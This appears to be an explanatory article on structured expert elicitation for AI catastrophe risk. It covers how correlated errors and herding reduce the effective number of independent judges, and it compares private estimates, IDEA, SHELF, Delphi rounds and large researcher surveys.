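# Structured expert elicitation and independent judgment about AI catastrophe

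## Why independent judgments matter and how they are lost

Structured expert elicitation is the collection of expert judgments, usually as probabilities, by a fixed procedure that controls what the panelists see and when they see it. Risk analysts use it when measurements are lacking. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, gave the limited supply of "hard data" as a reason why experts' judgments matter in their field. That shortage is extreme for the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Studies define such a catastrophe differently, from the death of a tenth of humanity to extinction. Under any of these definitions, there are no past cases to count, and nobody will find out soon whether a forecast was right.

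Counting past cases gives a base rate, the frequency of an event within a group of comparable situations, which forecasters call a reference class. A car insurer's reference class is similar drivers, whose accident records supply the base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction through AI has no reference class. They say even the risk from asteroids is easier to estimate, because people have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. The substitute classes people have tried for AI give widely varying estimates. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several and got starting probabilities for human extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff took this as a non-speculative case for concern, and it may be one, but the range is more than 1,600-fold,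 so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of class. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far does not help either. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few deaths for a trend line, and that the trend would describe today's systems instead of the future ones that people worry about.

When an event has no base rate, people usually trust forecasters who have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to an event as different as an AI catastrophe. They also compare a forecaster who gives the true probability of every event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scores better. That figure depends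 on their set-up, in which the two forecast different events and few of the events are rare. Far fewer forecasts would be enough if both forecast the same list of rare events, but nobody has such a list for events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

Decision-makers ask each member of a panel for a probability judgment, a number between 0 and 100% for how likely the member thinks an event is. The organizers usually publish the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Extreme answers affect the median less than the mean. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), students estimated the population density of Switzerland, which was 184. The mean of their first guesses was 2,644 and the median was 130.

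Panels on AI risk draw mainly on domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the risk in question, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. How much weight either estimate deserves depends partly on how many independent judgments went into it, which can be far fewer than the number of panelists.

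### The effective number of judges

Pooling answers works because errors cancel. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* retells the founding case, in which Francis Galton took 784 farmers' guesses at the weight of an ox and found that the median was more accurate than the individual guesses. Some farmers had guessed too high and others too low, each for their own reasons. Independence is the degree to which panelists' errors are uncorrelated, so the judgments of two people who have never spoken may still not be independent.

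Suppose each panelist's error has two parts, one that the whole panel shares and one that belongs to that panelist alone. Averaging a hundred answers shrinks the private parts almost to nothing. It leaves the shared part exactly where it was. The correlation between any two panelists' errors, written ρ, is then the shared part's proportion of the total variance (the average squared size of the error, if errors average out to zero over many questions). If σ² is the variance of one panelist's error, the mean of n panelists has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. A panel of m fully independent people would have σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judges:

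effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent judges on a panel of n falls from n when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) to 1 when their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). In a large panel, even a low correlation reduces it sharply. If the errors of 100 judges correlate at 0.2, the panel is worth only 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 4.8, independent judges. Adding more judges would hardly help, because as n grows the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, and 1/ρ is 5 when ρ is 0.2.

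| Panel size | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as a smaller set of independent ones, and noted that the upper bounds on that information tend to be low. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found a similar equivalence for experts who state probabilities. The formula above comes from survey statistics, where its denominator is called the "design effect". *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) states the formula's main assumption, that every pair of judges has the same correlation. Real panels have clusters, so the single ρ is an average over pairs whose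 correlations may differ a good deal. The formula also applies to means, while panels on AI risk mostly publish medians, which are no better at removing an error that everyone shares.

Nobody knows ρ for any panel on AI catastrophe, and the 0.2 used here is only illustrative. Measuring ρ directly requires questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026) did this with nine language models from seven families. The models labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from, contradicted or was neutral toward the other, and the majority view of 100 human annotators was taken as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges amounted to about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. A second method, which does not assume that all pairs of judges are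 equally correlated, gave almost the same estimate.

When the nine models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. These results don't show how strongly people's judgments are correlated, but the same arithmetic applies to people and language models.

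### Three routes to shared error

Independence is lost most visibly when panelists hear each other's numbers. For example, a panelist who was about to answer 10% learns that everyone else is near 1% and lowers the estimate. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two motives: people may believe that the others know more, or they may feel uncomfortable standing apart from the crowd. In either case the panelist is herding, which means moving an estimate toward other people's because they hold it, not because of the reasons they give. Deferring to better-informed people can be sensible for the individual, but it harms the panel because the pooled judgment loses whatever that person privately knew.

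The harm from social influence depends on whom people follow. If all 100 panelists move halfway toward the panel's mean, the mean does not change, but the answers bunch together, and anyone who reads the narrow spread as a sign of accuracy will be misled. If they all move halfway toward whoever spoke first, that speaker's private error spreads to everyone, and the variance that private errors add to the panel's mean rises from a hundredth of one person's variance to about a quarter of it. The results of the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues were closer to the milder case, with less diversity, no significant gain in accuracy and more confidence. In other experiments, social influence has sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, trace this conflict partly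 to how the network of influence interacts with people's initial estimates.

Errors also correlate when panelists have learned from the same sources beforehand. Twenty people who have read the same forecast of computing power will all inherit its mistakes, however strictly the organizers keep them apart. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, treated this as a problem for whoever combines the opinions, and Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, notes that shared information can bias the mean of even a large and skilled crowd. Kohli's nine models illustrate the problem clearly because they answered separately and could not have copied one another.

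Experts can disagree about which evidence matters and still make correlated judgments. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models the correlation between two judges as a result of five things: the number of cues available, how strongly the cues correlate with each other, how far the judges differentiate between them, the weight each judge gives each cue, and how consistently the judges apply their own weights. The correlation among the cues was central. When cues move together, judges who rely on different ones will reach similar conclusions. In AI, someone who looks at benchmark scores and someone who looks at company revenue may feel that they are reasoning from different evidence, though both figures could reflect the same few products.

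The way panelists are selected can also make their judgments less independent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people become AI researchers partly because they already believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who reinforce that belief. They see a similar selection effect among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long worried about extinction risks. People who think doom is likely may be more inclined to take up forecasting. This differs from shared reading because people drawn from the same network can bring the same assumptions to material none of them has seen before.

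Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published estimates are probably too high. They offer plausible mechanisms but no measurement. Other filters could bias the estimates downward, for instance if people earn good forecasting records by betting that dramatic things will not happen. The effective number of independent judgments is low in both cases, because it depends on how much error the panelists share, whatever its direction.

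A procedure can block only the first of these routes, hearing others' numbers. Organizers can remove that source of correlation, at least from the first round, by collecting every estimate in private before sharing any. The reading and the recruitment happen before the elicitation begins, but organizers can reduce their effect by recruiting from several disciplines and social circles, and they can try to measure the correlation that remains.

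Shared error is hard to measure because it shifts all the answers together and so doesn't show up in their spread. The usual approach is to compare past forecasts with outcomes, but *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains that estimates of skill and correlation introduce errors of their own, and that with little history a simple average often does better than a pool that tries to correct for skill and correlation. AI catastrophe has no such history. Palley and Soll's *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes a method that doesn't need one. Each respondent gives a best estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's answers. Respondents who know only what everyone knows will expect others to agree with them, while those with private evidence will expect a gap, which helps to separate private from shared information.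 In several studies the method could significantly outperform the simple average. However, it depends on respondents having private information, and much of the case for and against AI catastrophe consists of public argument.

### Learning from an argument and copying a number

Agreement is not a bad sign in itself. The blog post *Collective Wisdom* (2011) quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's point that a pure doctrine of independence implies science would progress faster if scientists did not collaborate or read one another's papers. Hardly anyone believes that. A panelist who changes her answer after hearing of a flaw in her reasoning has learned something. If ten others change theirs for the same reason, the panel's answers move closer together and, if the flaw was real, closer to the truth.

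The formula can mislead here because it compares a panel with one of its own members and doesn't measure how accurate that member is. The 100 judges from before each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, so their mean has an error variance of about 0.21. Suppose they then argue, and the arguments are good enough to cut each person's variance to 0.3 while the correlation rises to 0.6. The effective number drops from 4.8 to about 1.7, but the error variance of the mean also falls, to about 0.18, so the panel is more accurate despite being less independent. If the judges had merely copied one another, the correlation would have risen without this gain in accuracy.

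The optimistic case has some experimental support. Navajas and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, let people discuss general-knowledge questions face to face in small groups and then pooled the answers across groups. WBGO (2018), a public radio station, reported that the average of four such groups was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual estimates. The gain did not extend to questions the groups had not discussed. In a follow-up with 100 students, most groups reported sharing arguments rather than deferring to the most confident member. The design probably explains part of the gain, since people could argue within a group but no group could influence another.

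These questions had checkable answers, and someone in the group might well have known a relevant fact. The evidence came from one large study and one small one. On AI catastrophe, a persuasive argument may be wrong, and a panel that adopts it will have converged on an error for what looked like good reasons. An observer who sees only the estimates cannot tell whether panelists learned something, were persuaded by a wrong argument, or followed one another. It helps to have each panelist's estimate from before the discussion, the reasons others then gave, and the panelist's own account of why the estimate changed.

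Researchers have developed several procedures to address these difficulties. The simplest collects private estimates before any discussion. The Delphi method repeats an anonymous questionnaire and shows panelists a summary of the previous round's answers and reasons. Persuasion tournaments pay people to change one another's minds. In adversarial collaborations, opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Other methods score forecasters before the outcome is known, for example on how well they predict other panelists' answers.

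## Private estimates before discussion

Once a panel has talked, nobody can reconstruct what each member would have answered alone. The simplest way to preserve those answers is to have everyone write down an estimate first, then talk, then estimate again. Two established methods, IDEA and SHELF, follow this sequence, and researchers have recently used IDEA for questions about AI misuse.

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, though panelists already give a first estimate during the "investigate" step. Before that, the organizers have to word the question precisely enough that two people with the same beliefs about the world would give the same answer. The panelists then read the same background material and answer alone. If the question is about a quantity, each of them gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and finally their percentage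 confidence that the true value lies in that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which adopts IDEA for estimating harm from AI, describes this format as a way to reduce overconfidence. Naming the extremes first makes people consider how they could be wrong in both directions before they commit to a best guess. For the probability of a single event, organizers usually leave out the confidence percentage.

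Since panelists choose their own confidence levels, their ranges are not directly comparable. The organizers therefore stretch or shrink them to a common level, often 80%. If L, B and U are a panelist's lowest value, best guess and highest value, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level, the new limits are:

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Someone who estimates that there are 20 to 60 active ransomware gangs, with a best guess of 30 and 50% confidence, ends up with an adjusted range of 14 to 78. The rule is crude, since real uncertainty need not grow in proportion to confidence, but it makes different people's ranges comparable.

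The organizers next show the panel all the answers, often under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, as Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Panelists don't have to agree. Each gives a second estimate afterward, and the organizers combine these mathematically, for example by taking their mean.

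SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, comes from the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. It begins much as IDEA does, but panelists describe their uncertainty in more detail. After a plausible range, each gives a median (the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below) and usually two quartiles, which divide each half again. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each person's answers and displays the curves side by side. Unlike IDEA, SHELF then requires the group to settle on a single curve, the one that a rational and impartial observer might hold after hearing the whole discussion. This suits an engineer or a drug regulator who needs one distribution to put into a model, but it also gives a forceful speaker more room to shape the result. The private curves are then the only evidence of how much disagreement the agreed curve leaves out.

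### An example with five panelists

Suppose five people estimate the probability that an AI-assisted cyberattack will kill at least 100 people by 2035. All the numbers here are invented.

| Panelist | First range | First best guess | Second best guess | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2–4% | 1% | 4% | Heard about deaths after attacks on hospitals |
| Ben | 1–8% | 3% | 3% | No change |
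| Chloe | 2–15% | 5% | 5% | No change |
| Dev | 4–25% | 10% | 6% | "I was on the high side" |
| Eva | 20–70% | 40% | 12% | Had counted any attack in which a chatbot wrote an email |

The median is 5% in both rounds, while the mean drops from 11.8% to 6% and the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 39 percentage points to 9. Someone who saw only the second column of guesses would conclude that these five people broadly agree, but the first column and the reasons for the changes make that less clear. Ana learned a fact, while Dev followed the group. Eva had been answering a different question from everyone else, so her 28-point drop is little evidence of what she believes.

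Now suppose the panel had started with the discussion, Eva had spoken first, and each of the others had moved a quarter of the way from their own number toward her 40%. The median would have been about 14%, nearly three times as high, because of a misreading nobody had yet noticed. The panel would also have had no record of the others' original estimates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%.

### Experiments on seeing other people's answers

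In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people share their estimates but not their reasons. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and paid them for accurate answers to six questions about geography and crime statistics. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw no one else's answers, some saw their group's average, and some saw every answer in their group.

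Seeing one another's answers made the students agree more closely and feel more confident, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers than before. This would matter a good deal to a decision-maker who uses the range to judge where the truth lies.

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) also let people see only numbers, yet many of their groups improved. Participants answered estimation questions online, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one person sat at the center and influenced all the rest. The equal networks became more accurate on average. The centralized networks moved toward the central person's answer,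 so they improved or got worse depending on where that answer lay.

Sharing numbers alone can make a group's mean estimate more accurate. Suppose panelist i starts at xᵢ and moves a fraction rᵢ of the way toward the group's mean, m. The new mean is then m plus the average of rᵢ(m − xᵢ). If everyone moves by the same fraction, that average is zero and the mean doesn't change. If people who are far off move more than people who are close, the mean shifts toward the truth. For example, if the true value is 100 and the guesses are 90, 110 and 250, the mean is 150. If the first two panelists move 10% of the way toward it and the third moves 60%, the mean falls to about 133. Becker and colleagues found in their data that more accurate participants tended to revise less.

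That result is plausible for questions like the calorie count of a meal, where someone who knows the subject has good reason to stand firm. Assuming it for AI catastrophe would be risky. Panelists may stand firm because they know more, or because they have defended the same position in public for ten years, and there are no outcomes to show which is more common. If the stubborn panelists were less accurate, the same mechanism would make the panel worse.

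Navajas and colleagues let people exchange reasons as well. At a public event in Buenos Aires, more than 5,000 audience members each answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five, discussed half of the questions for a minute each to reach a joint answer, and answered alone again. The average of four joint answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

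The result differs from Zurich's partly because a person can use a fact like "a floor is about three meters high" to correct an estimate, but someone who hears only "300" can just decide how far to move toward it. The separation between groups also matters. In Buenos Aires, one group's mistake could not spread to the next, whereas the Zurich average came from the same 12 people who had influenced one another. A panel on AI risk could copy the Buenos Aires design by splitting into groups that never talk to each other, but it would need enough groups for their errors to cancel.

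### Two panels on AI-assisted cyberattacks

The pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues did split its panel into two groups. The experts estimated the chance that a cybercrime gang, having already broken into a large American company, could create working malware with the help of a language model. This is a much narrower subject than a catastrophe. To describe how capable the model was, the researchers used Cybench, a collection of 40 security puzzles, each with a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts made estimates for five of these puzzles, assuming each time that the puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human times for the five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The experts also received a starting point from another study, in which professional forecasters had estimated that the gang would succeed 25% of the time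 without a language model.

The two-hour workshop took place online. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and enter a private estimate with a short rationale. They then looked at their group's answers, talked for five minutes, and had two and a half minutes to enter a final estimate. The organizers put colleagues from the same organization in different groups. Seven of the 20 invited experts stayed to the end, and the researchers later excluded two who had misread the question.

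Most answers hardly moved. The published table holds 29 pairs of first and second estimates, including some from the excluded experts. In 10 of those pairs the expert changed nothing, and the median change was one percentage point. The largest was a fall from 75% to 30% on the easiest puzzle, which looks like a misreading that the discussion caught. Averages for the five experts who answered on every puzzle, calculated from the same table, show a different side of the data:

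| Fastest human solution | Group A, first | Group A, second | Group B, first | Group B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.7% | 28.0% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 44.0% | 41.7% | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 h 3 min | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 h 4 min | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| 5 h 30 min | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% |

On the fourth puzzle, the answers in group A ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Over the same few minutes, the gap between the two groups' averages widened from 18 points to 25. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues report that each group had settled on its own rationale. Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than the puzzles, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the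 other. The average over all five experts for the hardest puzzle is 58%, but no expert's own estimate was close to that.

Part of the explanation may be that the two groups herded in opposite directions. But a disagreement about whether puzzles resemble real attacks would also produce small gaps on easy puzzles and large ones on hard puzzles, even if nobody had spoken. With three experts in one group and two in the other, chance could also have put the optimists on one side. The private estimates on the later puzzles don't help to settle this, because the experts had by then discussed the earlier puzzles together. One member of group B wrote in the rationale for the last puzzle that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard a task was to how closely it resembled a real network. Giving the hardest puzzle to a few experts who had not attended the earlier discussions would have been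 an easy way to separate these explanations.

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues 2025; cited in other papers under co-author Barrett's name), followed in December 2025. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated every part of one attack scenario: how many attackers there would be, how often each would try, how likely they were to succeed at each step, and how much damage they would do. The experts again gave their estimates in two rounds, with a facilitated discussion in between. A model of this kind can contain dozens of quantities, each needing an estimate at five levels of AI capability, so the accompanying *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has experts complete the two rounds in their own time over a longer period.

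The study's main findings concern the spread of the answers more than the revisions. Experts differed far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities, partly because only probabilities are capped at 100%. The spread also grew as the puzzles describing the AI's abilities became harder, as it had in the pilot. Experts also differed widely in how confident they were about their own uncertainty.

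Experts may still misunderstand a question after two rounds. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated both cybersecurity studies with panels of language models playing the experts. (This is not the Lorenz who ran the Zurich experiment.) On one quantity in the nine-expert study, the models' answers differed systematically from the humans'. Lorenz and Fritz concluded that the question was ambiguous about which conditions it assumed, and they got consistent estimates after stating the conditions explicitly. If they are right, the experts had discussed the scenario without fully settling what the quantity meant.

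### Surveys with no discussion

Most of the widely quoted figures on AI and extinction come from surveys, which stop after the first private estimate. The best-known series is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It ran the fourth round in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that invitations went to 19,874 addresses and that about 10% of recipients responded. After removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analyzed responses from 1,580 people.

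Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is broader than extinction. The median answer to the general version of the question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their answers. When AI Impacts combined all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If one or two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%.

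AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the three versions of the question, which are assigned to respondents at random. The first asks about future AI advances causing the outcome. The second asks about human inability to control advanced AI systems causing it, and the third adds "within the next 100 years". The second and third cover parts of what the first covers, so a consistent respondent could not give either a higher probability than the first. In 2023, though, the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the other two. Random assignment makes a real difference between the groups unlikely. Describing a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, although the tendency to use round numbers could again have exaggerated a small difference. In the newest round, the mean over all three versions was 18.2%, almost the same as for the first, so the other two must have averaged close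 to that, though one could have been higher and the other lower.

Wording had a much larger effect on answers to the survey's questions about timing. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. Portfolio adds that the team behind the survey does not know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts also discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than under the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this effect, and that somebody who believes the risk is tiny would more naturally enter 0% or 1%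 than 5%. The second point is fair for AI researchers, but it does not show which format gives the better answer.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which thousands of researchers wrote about their concerns in their own words, and extinction was not prominent among them. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio cites, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results don't contradict the median of 10%, because a person can put the risk of extinction at 10% when asked for a number and still worry more about disinformation from day to day. They do mean that the 10% figure is partly a result of asking researchers for a number.

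The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. If many researchers declined for this reason, the published median would be too high. AI Impacts has reasonable evidence against a large effect. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, and the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

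Respondents who had barely considered the matter gave the same median as everyone else. This makes it implausible that worried activists dominated the survey, but these respondents' answers probably rest on a general impression that they share with their colleagues. If answers have a correlation of 0.2, the value the first section used for illustration, 1,580 respondents provide only as much information as 5 independent judges, and a panel of nine provides as much as about 3.5.

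### What a private first estimate cannot prevent

A private first round records what panelists thought before discussion, but it doesn't keep their second-round estimates independent. In a live discussion, a junior panelist can defer to a famous colleague without having heard a good reason. Delphi studies address this by keeping the discussion anonymous and in writing. The XPT also began with private forecasts, and its organizers kept the first-round numbers so they could measure any later changes.

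Organizers can also introduce a shared error through the materials they hand out. In the malware pilot, every expert received the 25% baseline before answering, and six of the seven first estimates on the easiest puzzle lay between 25% and 35%. If the forecasters who supplied the baseline were wrong, the whole panel probably shared some of their error. The experts also read the same puzzle descriptions, which a language model had helped to write, and saw the puzzles in order of difficulty. Some said afterward that this order had nudged them to raise their estimate each time. Keeping the estimates private did not remove these influences, because they reached each expert separately and pushed them all in the same direction.

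Other people's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are public before a study begins. The AI Impacts invitation links to the earlier surveys, though AI Impacts notes that the linked pages do not give extinction risk much prominence. A researcher who types 5% after remembering it from a headline has copied an answer as much as one who looks at another participant's screen. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), an extreme example, reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. None of the models saw another's answer, and their estimate of 10% matches the median in the newest survey of researchers. Their training text overlaps heavily and very likely includes reports of the earlier surveys, so their answers may add little to those surveys.

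## Anonymous feedback in rounds: the Delphi method

The Delphi method also starts with private estimates, but the panelists never meet. They exchange answers and reasons anonymously in writing, over two or more rounds.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. Because the subject was secret, they did not publish their first experiment until 1963, in *An experimental application of the Delphi method to the use of experts*. Seven experts put themselves in the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American munitions output by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires over several weeks. Their first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, and by the end the highest was about twice the lowest. The experiment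 showed that the procedure could produce agreement, but not that the agreement was accurate, because nobody has learned which estimate was closest.

Dalkey and Helmer wanted to avoid the pressures of a meeting. A junior analyst may hesitate to contradict a general, and a professor who has defended a number aloud may keep defending it to avoid looking foolish. Others give in to the most persuasive speaker. With an anonymous questionnaire, panelists can't tell the general's answers from the analyst's, and the professor can move from 40% to 10% without anyone on the panel knowing who changed. But panelists also can't tell which comment came from the person who knows the most.

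In that first experiment, Dalkey and Helmer passed on facts and considerations that the experts had raised, but tried to keep each expert from seeing the others' numbers. Later studies usually show the numbers. In a large RAND forecasting study published in 1964, Helmer and Theodore Gordon gave panelists the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, and asked people outside that range to explain their answers.

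Most Delphi studies now follow roughly this procedure. The organizers send out briefing materials and a questionnaire, and each panelist gives an estimate with a written reason. A facilitator, who knows who wrote what, removes the names and summarizes the answers and the main arguments for going higher or lower. The panelists read the summary and answer the same question again. The organizers either fix the number of rounds in advance or stop once the answers have settled. Answers can settle while the panel is still split into two camps, so a Delphi study does not have to end in agreement. Lorenz and Fritz cite an estimate that three rounds take three to four months.

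### Accuracy and manufactured agreement

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi's accuracy in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels were more accurate than simply pooled individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than groups that talked face to face in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

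A count of wins does not show how large the gains were. Rowe and Wright also warned that the typical laboratory version differed from what Dalkey and Helmer had in mind. Experimenters often recruited students, asked them almanac questions, and gave them little more than a median as feedback. These studies therefore support the claim that anonymous feedback can help people estimate things that someone could look up. Panels on AI catastrophe have more expertise and better feedback, but they face a much harder question, and the experiments do not show which of these differences matters more.

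An earlier experiment by the same two researchers, *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996), compared types of feedback. People who read others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but when they did change them, the new forecasts tended to be more accurate. This fits the contrast between Zurich, where students saw only numbers, and Buenos Aires, where people exchanged reasons.

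Harold Sackman, a psychologist at RAND itself, attacked the method in *Delphi Critique* (1975). He complained that Delphi researchers ignored psychologists' standards for questionnaires, asking vague questions, choosing experts by unclear criteria and seldom testing whether the answers were reliable. He thought anonymity encouraged careless answers because nobody would have to defend them. His most damaging charge was that Delphi produces an artificial consensus, because panelists learn where the middle of the group is and drift toward it, and the organizers then report the result as expert agreement. Sackman wanted institutions to drop conventional Delphi until somebody had established its scientific basis.

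Peter Goldschmidt replied that Sackman had judged the method by its worst applications. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the point, because people use Delphi when firm knowledge is unavailable and its value lies in the deliberation. Murray Turoff had already proposed a version called the policy Delphi, which aims to bring out the strongest opposing positions rather than reach agreement. Goldschmidt's reply answers the complaints about sloppy questionnaires fairly well, since better researchers can fix those. Coates's defense works for a study that collects arguments, but it is much weaker once someone quotes the final percentage, because readers want to know whether that percentage is right.

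Sackman's charge about consensus has some experimental support. In 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant described a Delphi study on the goals of a school of education in Virginia. The panelists at first rated one goal below average. The researchers then falsely told them that the group had rated it highly, and the panelists went on to rate it well above average. No named person had pressed them to change, and no argument supported the false rating. They may have assumed that the others knew something they didn't.

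A few small moves toward a median can make a panel look far more certain than it is. Suppose five panelists answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. They learn that the median is 5%, and in each of two further rounds everyone moves 30% of the way toward it. The answers now run from 3% to 22%, and the range has shrunk from 39 points to 19, though nobody has learned anything about the risk. The median is still 5%, so the herding would be invisible in a study that publishes only medians. A study that publishes means would report a lower risk, because the high answers started further from the median and their larger moves pulled the mean down from 13.6% to 9.2%.

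The rule that outliers must explain themselves can add to this pull toward the middle. Helmer and Gordon used it because it brings out unusual knowledge, but a tired panelist can avoid writing an explanation by moving their estimate into the middle range. Organizers could measure the pull by showing some panelists only the reasons and others both the reasons and the numbers. If the second group converged much more, the numbers would be responsible for the difference.

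### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to AI with a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, invited people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. The first two channels produced 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys, a response rate of 20%, so about 100 experts must have come through the other two.

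Panelists needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Universities employed the largest group, and only nine panelists reported working for a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Panelists also rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, and people often specialize in a risk because it worries them. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

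The list of risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. These range from discrimination and fraud to weapons, concentration of power and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Some categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under "dangerous capabilities" or under "weapons and cyberattacks".

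The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts, or 79%, completed all three. In the second and third rounds, panelists saw histograms of earlier answers and other experts' anonymous comments. Anonymity did not remove every sign of status, since some experts mentioned their own experience of running AI systems or founding a company, which could impress readers even though they could not check it.

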